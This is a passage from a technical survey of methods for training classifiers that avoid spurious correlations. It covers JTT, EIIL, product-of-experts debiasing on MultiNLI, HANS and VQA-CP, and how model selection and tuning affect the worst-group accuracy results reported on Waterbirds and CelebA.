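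This approach can fail, as Creager and colleagues showed by flipping a varying share of the labels in a dataset of coloured digits. When the share was high, a digit's colour predicted its label more reliably than its shape did. With more than 20% flipped, the ERM reference model relied on colour, and EIIL matched or exceeded a method that had been given environments. With less than 10% flipped, the reference model relied on shape and EIIL failed, although ERM itself did well. EIIL worked at every noise level when the reference model was built to use only colour. JTT can fail in the same way, because the errors of a model that uses the core feature reveal little about the spurious attribute.

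### Newer ways to find the exceptions

Garg and colleagues build the split between correctly classified and misclassified examples into the model. Their neural classification tree starts with one node for each class. After a round of training, each node splits into an "easy" branch for the examples the model classified correctly and a "hard" branch for the rest. The next round trains the model to predict the branch as well as the class, and the process can repeat. For a new image, the highest-scoring branch gives the class and indicates whether the image resembles the hard examples.

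After one split on Waterbirds, the hard branches contained 82% of the landbirds on water and 74% of the waterbirds on land. The tree reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA. Garg and colleagues list 86.7% and 81.1% for JTT, 87.3% and 81.3% for EIIL, and 92.5% and 84.4% for *ExMap*, which clusters heatmaps of the image regions behind each prediction. They took the figures for these other methods from earlier papers, so differences of a point or two mean little. The tree depends on the exceptions being harder to learn, and Garg and colleagues warn that severe class imbalance can fill a hard branch with majority examples.

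A fully trained network makes no errors on its training set, but it may still classify the exceptions less securely. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) tests this by blurring each training image and checking whether the prediction changes. Blurring should leave a background such as a lake recognisable but destroy the details the network relies on to classify memorised exceptions. On Waterbirds, the prediction changed for about 70% of the images in each minority group, compared with 7.3% of the landbirds on land and 3.5% of the waterbirds on water. The method needs neither early stopping nor group labels.

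Kumar then split each class into images whose prediction changed and images whose prediction did not, and sampled the four sets equally often. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, while the same procedure with true groups reached 85.8%. The evidence is preliminary because it comes from a single run on one dataset, with one blur strength and no comparison with JTT.

Kumar considers false alarms fairly harmless, but they may explain part of the remaining gap. Of the 462 images whose prediction changed, 293 belong to the majority groups, so the background still matches the bird in about 78% of the images sampled for the second stage. Sampling by true groups would lower this to 50%.

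## Product-of-experts debiasing: training around a biased model

JTT keeps only a list of its first model's errors. Product-of-experts debiasing (PoE) keeps the biased model's full probabilities and builds them into the main model's loss, so that the main model gains little by predicting what the spurious attribute already predicts. Researchers developed PoE mainly for natural language inference, the task behind MultiNLI, because it is easy to build a model for that task that relies on spurious attributes. A classifier that receives only the hypothesis cannot compare it with the premise, so any accuracy above chance must come from the crowdworkers' writing habits. He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, trained such a classifier on MultiNLI and measured 52.5% accuracy, compared with 35.4% for always choosing the most common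 label.

### Training on the product

The version by Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, has two stages. They first train a bias-only model on features that predict the label in the training data but not in the test data. For each example, this model assigns a probability $b_k$ to every class *k*. They then freeze it and train the main model, whose own probabilities are $p_k$, on the normalised product of the two:

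$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{p_k \, b_k}{\sum_j p_j \, b_j}, \qquad L = -\log \hat{p}_y$$

where *y* is the correct label. Only the main model's parameters change during this stage. After training, the bias-only model has no further use and the main model makes predictions alone.

Suppose a hypothesis contains "never" and the bias-only model gives contradiction a probability of 0.9 and the other two labels 0.05 each. If the main model gives entailment 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, the product is 82% for contradiction and 14% for entailment. On pairs that resemble the training data, the product may well be the better predictor, because "never" is correlated with contradiction there. Where that correlation no longer holds, the main model's prediction of entailment is the one to use.

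### Why multiply the probabilities?

Clark and colleagues derive the product from Bayes' rule. Split the input *x* into $x_b$, the features that the bias-only model uses, and $x_r$, everything else. Then

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x_b, x_r) \propto p(y \mid x_r) \; p(x_b \mid y, x_r)$$

Now assume that $x_b$ and $x_r$ are conditionally independent given the label. For example, among contradictions, the presence of "never" would have no connection with the rest of the sentence pair. The last factor then reduces to $p(x_b \mid y)$, and a second use of Bayes' rule turns it into $p(y \mid x_b)\,p(x_b)/p(y)$. Since $p(x_b)$ is the same for every label, it disappears in the normalisation:

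$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x_r) \; \frac{p(y \mid x_b)}{p(y)}$$

The bias-only model predicts $p(y \mid x_b)$, where $x_b$ is the spurious attribute. For the product of the two models to match $p(y \mid x)$, the main model has to predict $p(y \mid x_r)$, where $x_r$ is everything in the input except the spurious attribute. Training a model directly on $x_r$ is rarely possible, because removing the spurious attribute often changes the rest of the input too. For example, deleting "never" from a sentence changes what the sentence means.

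Clark and colleagues leave out the factor $p(y)$, which makes no difference on MultiNLI because its three labels are about equally common. With unequal classes, the main model would learn $p(y \mid x_r)/p(y)$ instead, which removes the class frequencies from its predictions.

The main model still receives the whole input, including "never". Nothing in its architecture stops it from using the word, so the method depends entirely on how the loss changes the gradients.

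### Gradients when the bias is right and when it is wrong

A classifier turns its class scores, or logits, into probabilities. For the PoE loss, the gradient with respect to the main model's score for class *k* is $\hat{p}_k - 1$ if *k* is the correct label and $\hat{p}_k$ otherwise. Ordinary cross-entropy has the same form with $p_k$ in place of $\hat{p}_k$. A negative gradient means the next update raises the score.

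Early in training, when the main model gives each label a probability of 1/3, the product for the earlier hypothesis with "never" equals the bias-only model's probabilities.

| Correct label and loss | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction, cross-entropy | −0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Contradiction, PoE | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Entailment, cross-entropy | 0.33 | −0.67 | 0.33 |
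| Entailment, PoE | 0.90 | −0.95 | 0.05 |

If the label is contradiction, PoE shrinks the gradient on the correct label's score from −0.67 to −0.10. If the label is entailment, the gradient grows to −0.95, and the update lowers the score for contradiction almost three times as strongly as cross-entropy would.

These changes cancel out if the bias-only model's probabilities are accurate. Of 100 hypotheses with "never", 90 would be contradictions and 10 would have other labels. Under PoE, their gradients on the contradiction score add up to 90 × (−0.10) + 10 × 0.90, or zero. Under cross-entropy, the total is about −57, so the network quickly learns to associate "never" with contradiction. If the main model began to favour contradiction under PoE whenever "never" appeared, $\hat{p}$ would rise above 0.9 and the average gradient would push the score back down.

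The gradients balance only if the bias-only model is well calibrated. If it assigned 0.99 to contradiction when the true share was 0.90, the gradients would sum to +9 instead of zero, and the main model would learn to treat "never" as evidence *against* contradiction.

Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, describe how the gradient depends on the bias-only model's confidence. With two classes, let *m* be the main model's score for the correct label and *w* the bias-only model's score. The gradient is σ(*m* + *w*) − 1, where σ is the logistic function, which converts a score into a probability. Suppose that *m* is 0, so the main model is undecided:

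- If the bias-only model is certain and right, with *w* = 5, the gradient is −0.007 and training practically ignores the example.
- If it is uncertain, with *w* = 0, the gradient is −0.5, exactly as under cross-entropy.
- If it is certain and wrong, with *w* = −5, the gradient is −0.993. Even after *m* has risen to 5, which would normally be enough to end learning on the example, the gradient is still −0.5.

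He and colleagues arrived at the same loss by a different route. They add the scores of the two models and train the main model on the residual, meaning whatever the biased classifier has left unexplained. Expanding the logarithm shows how this differs from standard training:

$$-\log \hat{p}_y = -\log p_y + \log \sum_k b_k \, p_k - \log b_y$$

The last term is constant because the bias-only model is frozen. The middle term penalizes overlap between the two models' probabilities on every example, whatever its label.

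Under this formula, if the bias-only model is certain and right on *every* training example, all the gradients are zero and the main model learns nothing. PoE therefore needs exceptions to the bias in the training data, just as JTT and group DRO do. He and colleagues tested how few exceptions are enough by adding a word to each hypothesis. The word named the correct label at a set rate and a random label otherwise. At a rate of 90%, standard training lost about 20 points of accuracy on test pairs where the added word was random. PoE lost at most about 5 points, although its bias-only model was a general hypothesis-only classifier with no information about which word was the problem.

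### Where reweighting and independence fail

A simpler method uses the bias-only model just to weight each example by $1 - b_y$. Clark and colleagues compared this method with PoE on three modified versions of MultiNLI. In each version, they added a token to the start of the hypothesis and gave the bias-only model only that token. They made the token random at test time.

In the Indicator version, the token names the correct label 80% of the time. Reweighting works fairly well here. An example with a matching token gets a weight of 0.2 and one with a misleading token gets 0.9, so matching examples fall from 80% of the data to 47% of the total weight.

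In the Excluder version, the token names the correct label only 3% of the time, so it mostly rules a label out. The bias-only model gives that label a probability of 0.03 and the other two 0.485 each. Reweighting then gives 97% of the examples the same weight, 0.515, and the remaining 3% a weight of 0.97. This raises the smaller group's share only to 5.5%, far from the one third at which the token would carry no information. PoE can use the bias-only model's whole distribution, which already gives the excluded label a low probability, so the main model doesn't have to learn to rule that label out from the token.

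| Accuracy with random tokens | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.4% | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| Reweighting | 75.4% | 70.4% | 69.8% |
| PoE | 76.3% | 77.3% | 71.9% |
| Learned-mixin | 76.3% | 77.8% | 75.8% |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 76.8% | 77.9% | 75.8% |
| Standard training on random tokens | 78.9% | 78.9% | 78.9% |

The Dependent version breaks the independence assumption. In 80% of the examples, the token at the start indicates the correct label with 90% probability, and the hypothesis ends in "0". In the other 20%, the token is random and the hypothesis ends in "1". The main model can therefore use the last character to detect whether the token is reliable, but the bias-only model receives only the token, so its prediction averages over both cases. It gives the indicated label a probability of about 0.79 every time.

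When the hypothesis ends in "1", the bias-only model's probability of 0.79 for the named label is far too high, and the main model can lower the loss by giving that label less probability. With no other evidence about the label, the main model would have to give the named label only 6% to cancel the error completely. The model that Clark and colleagues trained gave it 22.5% on average, where 33% would be neutral. Used without the bias-only model, the main model is therefore biased against the named label. When the hypothesis ends in "0", 0.79 is too low, and the same reasoning implies that the main model keeps some of the original bias to make up the difference.

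A main model that compensates in this way also has to represent the spurious attribute internally. That would fit the title claim of *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021), which studies several such losses. A model may rely less on an attribute in its predictions and still contain plenty of information about it.

### Learned-mixin and its entropy penalty

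Learned-mixin, an extension by Clark and colleagues, lets the main model decide how much the bias-only model should count for each input:

$$\hat{p}_k \propto p_k \, b_k^{\,g(x)}, \qquad g(x) = \log\left(1 + e^{\,v \cdot h(x)}\right)$$

Here *h*(*x*) is the output of the main model's last hidden layer, and *v* is a vector that the model learns along with its other parameters. The formula for *g* keeps it positive, so the model cannot reverse the bias. With *g* = 1 this is ordinary PoE, and with *g* = 0 the bias-only model has no effect. In the Dependent test, *g* was close to zero when the token was random and averaged 1.91 when it was informative. The main model gave the named label 34.5% in the case where PoE had given it 22.5%.

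This freedom has a drawback. The model can set *g* to zero everywhere and learn the spurious attribute itself, which turns the method back into standard training. Clark and colleagues counter this by adding a penalty on the entropy of the scaled bias:

$$R = \lambda \, H\!\left(\frac{b^{\,g(x)}}{\sum_j b_j^{\,g(x)}}\right)$$

Entropy *H* is highest for a uniform distribution. The bias-only model's prediction of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 has an entropy of 1.10 at *g* = 0, 0.39 at *g* = 1 and 0.04 at *g* = 2, so the penalty pushes *g* towards larger values.

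The penalty matters most for question answering. Each passage in Adversarial SQuAD includes an added sentence that shares many words with the question but doesn't contain the answer. The bias-only model picks sentences by the words they share with the question. Results are F1 scores, which measure how much the predicted answer overlaps with the correct one. Without the penalty, *g* averaged 0.13 in one version of the test, and learned-mixin scored 42.3, no better than standard training's 42.5. With the penalty, *g* averaged 5.16 and the score rose to 51.8, while plain PoE reached 47.2. On ordinary SQuAD passages, the penalised version scored 75.9, compared with 80.6 for standard training.

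However, Clark and colleagues chose λ on the test set because they had no validation data with a similar shift. They acknowledge this as an important caveat, and it could matter a good deal, since the chosen values range from 0.005 to 2.0. A user without the test data could not choose λ this way. The results for plain PoE and for learned-mixin without the penalty do not depend on this tuning.

### VQA-CP: questions about images

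In visual question answering, a model receives an image and a question about it. Many questions have a typical answer, such as "2" for questions that begin with "How many", so a model can do well without using the image. Agrawal and colleagues built VQA-CP ("CP" stands for "changing priors") by redistributing the questions of an existing dataset so that typical answers differ between training and testing. For questions that begin with "What sport", the most common answer is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set.

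Clark and colleagues gave their bias-only model only the question's type, one of 65 categories based on its opening words. A question can have several acceptable answers, so they treated each possible answer as a separate yes-or-no classification and applied the product of experts to each.

| Method | VQA-CP accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 39.2% |
| Reweighting | 40.1% |
| PoE | 39.9% |
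| Learned-mixin | 48.7% |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 52.1% |

Plain PoE improved accuracy by less than a point, whereas learned-mixin added more than 9 points without the tuned penalty. The question type predicts the answer much better for some questions than for others, and *g* tends to be higher where it does. For "Is this a black bear?", where the typical answer "no" was correct, *g* was 4.65. For "Is this a photo or painting?", which has the same question type but cannot be answered "no", *g* was 0. Across the test set, *g* had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the expected accuracy of the bias-only model.

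A model could score higher on VQA-CP without using the image better, by avoiding answers that are typical in training, since these are less common in the test set. Tuning the penalty on this test set could favour a value of λ that makes the model overcorrect in this way.

### HANS: word overlap in sentence pairs

MultiNLI has a second spurious attribute besides negation. Hypotheses that repeat the words of the premise are usually entailed by it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built HANS to expose models that rely on this. It has 30,000 pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, and in half of them the premise does not entail the hypothesis. These non-entailment pairs come in three kinds:

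- In lexical overlap, the words appear in a different order. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor".
- In a subsequence, the hypothesis is a run of consecutive words from the premise, as in "The senator near the lawyer danced" and "The lawyer danced".
- In a constituent, it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, as in "The lawyers resigned, or the artist slept" and "The artist slept".

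HANS has only two labels, so a prediction of contradiction or neutral counts as non-entailment. Always answering "entailment" gives 50%.

Sanh and colleagues trained BERT, a pretrained text network with 110 million parameters, on MultiNLI. Their bias-only model was TinyBERT, a 4-million-parameter version trained on the same data with ordinary cross-entropy. They averaged the results over six runs.

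| Accuracy | MultiNLI | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT (bias-only model) | 66.9% | 99.8% | 0.4% |
| BERT, standard training | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% |
| BERT, PoE | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% |
| BERT, PoE plus cross-entropy | 83.3% | 94.5% | 41.4% |

PoE raised accuracy on non-entailment from 26.7% to 56.4%, but lowered it by 17 points on entailment and by 3 on MultiNLI. The two halves of HANS are equal in size, so overall accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.8%. Much of the improvement on non-entailment could therefore come from the model answering "non-entailment" more often when the words overlap, rather than from telling the two cases apart better. A model that only shifted its answers would have the same overall accuracy as before, so the 6-point rise is the better measure of the benefit. The results also vary a lot between runs, with standard deviations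 of 8 points on entailment and 6 on non-entailment.

The last row shows the result of adding ordinary cross-entropy to the PoE loss with a weight of 0.3. This recovers most of the lost accuracy on entailment and MultiNLI but loses half of the gain on non-entailment.

Learned-mixin had no advantage on this task. In Clark and colleagues' experiments, which used hand-built overlap features, BERT reached 67.9% on HANS with plain PoE, 64.0% with learned-mixin and 66.2% with the entropy penalty. Simple reweighting did best, at 69.2%. Clark and colleagues also noticed large differences between runs and suspected that combining two models made training less stable.

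### Hand-built bias-only models

Researchers have to decide what the bias-only model should capture. The most direct approach is to restrict its input, for example to the hypothesis or the question type, or to give it hand-chosen features. For HANS, Clark and colleagues used a linear classifier with five features, including the share of hypothesis words that appear in the premise.

A hand-built model protects mainly against the attribute it was built for, according to Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*. They tested BERT on HANS and on the hard part of MultiNLI, the pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. With a hypothesis-only model in the product, accuracy rose from 77.6% to 79.2% on the hard pairs but fell from 61.9% to 60.4% on HANS. With a model that used overlap features instead, accuracy rose to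 66.3% on HANS but by only 0.4 points on the hard pairs. Multiplying the main model's probabilities by those of both bias-only models gave 78.6% on the hard pairs and 68.0% on HANS, so one main model can train around more than one attribute at once.

He et al. found that the protection was less specific to the bias being modeled. They measured F1, which combines precision and recall, on the non-entailment pairs of HANS, separately for the three kinds of pairs. Standard training averaged about 7. PoE averaged 58 with hand-built overlap features, and still averaged 48 with a hypothesis-only model, which cannot detect overlap. Some of the gain may come from longer training, since their PoE models trained for eight epochs and the standard model for only four.

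Their results also show that a bias-only model can capture too much. One was a bag-of-words model, which adds up the word vectors of each sentence and ignores their order. It reached 66.1% accuracy on MultiNLI, so it had evidently learned much of the task as well as the spurious attributes. With this model in the product, BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 84.5% to 82.1%. An older network that also ignores word order fell further, from 72.2% to 56.3%, because PoE discouraged it from using word content and it had little else to use.

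### Training both models together

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues train the bias-only model and the main model at the same time, which removes a separate training stage. They train the bias-only model on its own cross-entropy loss and the main model on the loss for the product of the two models' predictions. If the two models share a component, such as a sentence encoder, they block gradients from the bias-only loss from reaching it, because those gradients would train the main model's encoder to represent the spurious attribute.

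The paper also tests debiased focal loss, which uses the bias-only model only for weights:

$$L = -(1 - b_y)^{\gamma} \log p_y$$

With γ = 1, this loss is the reweighting of Clark and colleagues. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues set γ to 2, which gives a weight of 0.01 to a contradiction whose correct label the bias-only model gives a probability of 0.9, and a weight of 0.90 to an exception whose correct label it gives a probability of 0.05. On HANS, this loss scored 69.3% and PoE scored 66.3%. On a fact-checking test in which the wording of a claim no longer predicts whether it is true, PoE scored 66.3%, this loss 64.0% and standard training 56.5%.

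Their experiments also show roughly how much tuning on the test set can add. They criticise Clark and colleagues for doing this, but they also chose γ on HANS to make the comparison fair. This raised the focal loss result by 2.7 points, more than half of PoE's 4.4-point gain over standard training.

### Bias-only models without a known bias

Building a biased model by hand requires knowing the spurious attribute in advance. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, avoid this by training a copy of the main model on a small random sample. Like LfF, this relies on a network learning the spurious attribute first. To test whether BERT does so, they appended a label code to 30% of the MultiNLI hypotheses, and the code usually matched the correct label. Early in training, BERT was right on almost every test pair with a correct code and wrong on almost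 every pair with a misleading one.

An early checkpoint of the main model was unsuitable as the biased model because its predictions were too uncertain, mostly with a probability of about 0.4, where a uniform guess is 0.33. PoE with such a model is close to standard training. Utama and colleagues instead trained a model for several epochs on about 2,000 examples, so that it relied on the bias and made confident predictions. They then used its predictions on the *other* training examples, which it had not seen and so could not have memorised.

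A model of this kind can capture several biases at once, so PoE suppresses the gradients on more examples. To let the main model learn from these as well, the team gradually flattens the bias-only probabilities:

$$b_k \leftarrow \frac{b_k^{\,\alpha_t}}{\sum_j b_j^{\,\alpha_t}}, \qquad \alpha_t = 1 - \frac{t}{T}(1 - a)$$

where *t* is the current training step, *T* is the total number of steps and *a* is the final value of the exponent. At α = 0.5, for example, a prediction of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 becomes 0.68, 0.16 and 0.16. The exponent has the same effect as *g* in learned-mixin, but it depends on the stage of training instead of the input. If *a* were 0, training would end with ordinary cross-entropy, and the main model might learn the spurious attribute after all.

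The drawbacks are clearer on a paraphrase task, where the model decides whether two Quora questions are duplicates. On PAWS, a test set of pairs with many words in common, the F1 score for non-duplicates rose from 17.6 under standard training to 69.4 with PoE and no prior knowledge of the bias. But the F1 score for duplicates in the original Quora data fell from 87.9 to 77.4. With a bias-only model designed to capture word overlap, the scores were 61.2 on PAWS and 84.3 on the Quora data, a smaller gain and a much smaller loss.

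### How small should the bias-only model be?

Sanh and colleagues limit the model's size instead of its data. To see what their small model, TinyBERT, had learned, they sorted 1,000 training examples on which it was confidently wrong. It had predicted contradiction for 46% of them, and nearly all of those had a negation word in the hypothesis. It had predicted entailment for another 51%, and most of these had at least five words in common between the two sentences. TinyBERT had learned both known spurious attributes without any guidance.

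A larger bias-only model learns more of the task, and PoE then steers the main model away from the core feature too. Moderately larger bias-only models improved the main model's accuracy on the non-entailment half of HANS but lowered it on MultiNLI. With a bias-only model of 41 million parameters, the main model answered "non-entailment" for almost every HANS pair, so it was right on 97% of the non-entailment pairs but only 3% of the entailment pairs. Its accuracy on MultiNLI was 28%, below the 33% expected from random guessing.

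This collapse follows from the gradients when the bias-only model is overconfident. The larger bias-only model had trained on the same examples as the main model and was probably more confident on them than its accuracy on new data justified. Training the product then pushes the main model to favor the opposite answers, so its predictions are worse than chance when it is used alone. Anyone who chose the bias-only model's size by the main model's accuracy on the non-entailment half of HANS would have picked the larger one.

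### Bias experts

Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, change the task that the bias-only model learns. With three classes, the probabilities must sum to 1, so lowering the probability of one class raises the others. A model that finds no sign of contradiction may then confidently predict "neutral" for lack of an alternative. Jeon and colleagues replace the single model with one binary classifier per class, called a bias expert, which only separates its class from the rest. In their measurements, binary classifiers became confident more quickly on examples that fit the bias and more slowly on the exceptions, as a bias-only model should.

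A small auxiliary model first learns the ordinary task. Each expert then trains with weights based on the auxiliary model's confidence, which emphasise the easy examples of its own class and the hard examples of the other classes. Finally, a softmax turns the experts' outputs into a single distribution *b* for the PoE loss. Jeon and colleagues add cross-entropy to this loss with a weight of 0.3, the same weight that Sanh and colleagues used.

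The table compares the sources of the bias-only model on HANS. All main models are BERT with 110 million parameters.

| Bias-only model | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 84.5% | 62.4% |
| Overlap features, trained first | 83.0% | 67.9% |
| Overlap features, trained jointly | 84.2% | 66.3% |
| Copy of BERT trained on 2,000 examples | 80.7% | 68.5% |
| The same copy, with flattening | 81.9% | 66.8% |
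| TinyBERT | 81.4% | 68.8% |
| TinyBERT, plus cross-entropy | 83.3% | 67.9% |
| Bias experts, plus cross-entropy | 82.7% | 72.6% |

Every version except the bias experts scores between 66% and 69% on HANS, and these differences are hardly larger than the variation between runs. Knowing the bias in advance therefore made little difference to the gain on HANS, though training with the hand-built models generally lowered MultiNLI accuracy less.

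The bias experts' advantage comes mostly from one kind of pair. On non-entailment pairs with the words in a different order, they reached 83.7%, compared with 66.0% for TinyBERT with cross-entropy. On subsequences, the main model's accuracy rose only from 18.0% to 26.4%. Jeon and colleagues set the strength of the experts' weighting to 0.2, the value at which HANS accuracy peaked in their own comparison of settings. They leave tuning without leaking information about the bias to future work.

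### A 2026 study that leaves out the product

The method also appears to work on a newer network. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, Mathew (2026) trained ELECTRA-small, a pretrained network with 14 million parameters, on SNLI, an older inference dataset based on image captions. Accuracy was 89.3% with standard training and 89.1% with product-of-experts training. Agreement with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.9% to 45.0%, which Mathew presents as evidence of debiasing.

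But the loss in the paper contains no product. It multiplies each example's cross-entropy by a weight that depends on the hypothesis-only model's confidence:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{\left(\max_k b_k\right)^{1.5} + \epsilon}$$

where ε is a small constant. The weight uses the highest probability, whichever label it belongs to, and not the probability of the correct label. A hypothesis with "never" that the model predicts to be a contradiction at 0.9 therefore gets the same weight whether the true label is contradiction or entailment. PoE and the reweighting of Clark and colleagues both favour the exceptions in this situation. Mathew's formula reduces the influence of all hypotheses with "never", but 90% of those that remain in the weighted data are still contradictions, so a network can still learn the correlation from them.

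Several of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. The abstract gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7%, but the results section gives 45.8%. If 57.7% were the test-set accuracy, the hypothesis-only model and a main model with 89.1% accuracy would both be right on at least 46.8% of the examples, so the reported agreement of 45.0% would be impossible. The example weights do not follow from the formula. Weights at confidences of 0.38 and 0.91 should differ by a factor of 3.7, but the listed weights of 2.74 and 0.27 differ by a factor of 10.

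According to the abstract, the exponent of 1.5 worked best in an ablation (a comparison of versions with different settings). However, the caption of the corresponding figure describes this ablation as simulated, so it cannot support the choice. Mathew did not test the model on HANS. On 150 SNLI pairs with both negation and word overlap, accuracy was 82.7%, versus 78.9% for standard training, a difference of about six pairs.

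## Model selection and independent comparisons

Every method covered so far has settings to choose, such as the number of epochs, the strength of the L2 penalty or JTT's upweighting factor. Researchers usually train a model with each combination of settings, measure its accuracy on a validation set and keep the best one. If they select for worst-group accuracy, the validation set needs group labels, even for a method such as JTT that uses none in training.

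### Tuning with and without group labels

Liu and colleagues measured this dependence using three methods that train without group labels. They tuned each method once for worst-group accuracy on the validation set and once for average accuracy.

| Worst-group test accuracy | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | Waterbirds, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average |
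|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| LfF | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

JTT tuned without validation group labels has lower worst-group accuracy than plain ERM tuned with them. The JTT team's ERM models, tuned for worst-group accuracy, reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA.

Tuning for average accuracy typically selected a weaker L2 penalty and longer training, which let a network memorise the exceptions. It also rejects JTT's best Waterbirds model, which has an average accuracy of 93.3%, compared with 97.3% for ERM. Because JTT with an upweighting factor of 1 is the same as ERM, tuning this way can turn the method back into standard training.

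### Smaller and more skewed validation sets

Labelling a validation set takes less work than labelling a training set, which is 2 to 10 times larger in these benchmarks. Liu and colleagues tuned JTT on smaller and smaller parts of the validation sets to see how few labels are enough.

| Share of the validation set | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All | 86.7% | 81.1% |
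| One fifth | 84.0% | 81.1% |
| One tenth | 86.9% | 81.1% |
| One twentieth | 76.0% | 82.2% |

The drop at one twentieth of the validation set is on Waterbirds, although the paper's caption attributes it to CelebA. One tenth of the Waterbirds validation set is only 119 images, so JTT can do well with very few group labels.

However, these 119 images are unusually informative because half of the waterbirds in the validation set are on land. If waterbirds are as common in the validation set as in the training set, the full validation set has about 140 waterbirds on land, one tenth of it has 14, and one twentieth has 7. With 7 images, one error changes the group's accuracy by 14 points, and a poor setting can look best by chance. One twentieth of the CelebA set probably contains only 8 or 9 blond men, so its good result may also be partly luck.

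A validation set from the same source as the Waterbirds training data would have the same skew. Only 1.2% of its images, or about 14 of 1,199, would show waterbirds on land. Matching the number of waterbirds on land in the 119 balanced images would require labelling about ten times as many images.

### Selection rules that need no group labels

The simplest rule without group labels is to select by average validation accuracy. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, measured how much this lowers worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. The table gives the mean worst-group accuracy over the four datasets for five of their seven methods. The last column subtracts the published losses from the figures before it.

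| Method | Group labels in training | Selected by worst group | Selected by average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| JTT | No | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Class reweighting | No | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5% | 65.6% |

ERM with group labels only in the validation set reached 73.5%, while group DRO with group labels only in the training set reached 65.6%. For someone who can label only one of the two sets, the validation set is therefore the better choice, and it is also smaller.

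A better rule may be to select by worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on whichever *label* the model does worst:

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{class}} = \min_{y} \Pr\left[f(x) = y \mid y\right]$$

Selecting the model with the highest worst-class accuracy on validation data requires class labels but no attribute labels. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found this criterion surprisingly effective in a benchmark of 20 methods on 12 datasets.

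The balanced validation set may make the rule look better on Waterbirds than it would be in practice. Half of the waterbirds in that set are on land, so raising accuracy on waterbirds on land by 20 points raises accuracy on all waterbirds by 10. With the training set's mixture, the same improvement would add only 1 point, which noise could easily hide.

On CelebA, blond men are only about 6% of blond people, but selecting by worst-class accuracy can work there for another reason. Blond is the rare label, and the ERM model of Liu and colleagues was less accurate on blond women than on non-blond women. The rule therefore favours models that predict "blond" more often, which also improves accuracy on blond men. If the classes were equal in size and the spurious attribute affected both equally, worst-class accuracy would be about the same as average accuracy, and selecting by it would not help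 in this way.

### How much the baselines vary

Because tuning has such a large effect, the same method can get very different results in different papers. The table lists worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for ERM and group DRO. All the experiments used a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet.

| Source | ERM | Group DRO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, standard settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 16.9 |
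| Sagawa and colleagues, tuned | 63.7% | 91.4% | 27.7 |
| Deng and colleagues | 70.0% | 86.7% | 16.7 |
| Liu and colleagues | 72.6% | 91.4% | 18.8 |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% | 87.1% | 1.6 |

The group DRO figure in the fourth row exactly matches the one from Sagawa and colleagues and probably comes from their paper, so the row compares models from two different teams.

Group DRO's gain over ERM ranges from less than 2 points to almost 28, mostly because the ERM baseline varies. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of learning rate, weight decay (a form of L2 penalty) and batch size for each method, with batches as small as two images. They also used worst-group accuracy to choose when to stop training. Their group DRO result is more than 4 points below the best one, perhaps because they did not tune the adjustment for group size, which is missing from their list of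 tuned settings.

JTT's advantage almost disappears in the same comparison. Liu and colleagues reported that JTT beat ERM by 14 points on Waterbirds and 34 on CelebA. In the experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, JTT was 0.1 points ahead on Waterbirds and 4 points behind on CelebA.

A gain of a few points over a figure from another paper is therefore weak evidence that a method is better. The tuned group DRO results in the table differ from one another by up to 4.7 points. The smallest CelebA group also has only about 180 test images, so an accuracy of 87% has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Small gains are more convincing when one team tunes both methods equally thoroughly and repeats the runs.

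### Simple data balancing

Idrissi and colleagues meet these conditions better than most. They ran every combination of settings five times and included four very simple methods. Group subsampling and group reweighting are the subsampling and upweighting described earlier. The other two methods balance classes instead of groups. Class subsampling cuts every class to the size of the smallest, and class reweighting samples training batches so that each class appears equally often on average.

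| Worst-group accuracy (± standard deviation) | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 85.5 ± 1.0% | 79.7 ± 3.7% |
| JTT | No | 85.6 ± 0.2% | 75.6 ± 7.7% |
| Class subsampling | No | 82.4 ± 1.7% | 79.9 ± 3.3% |
| Class reweighting | No | 86.1 ± 0.7% | 82.9 ± 2.2% |
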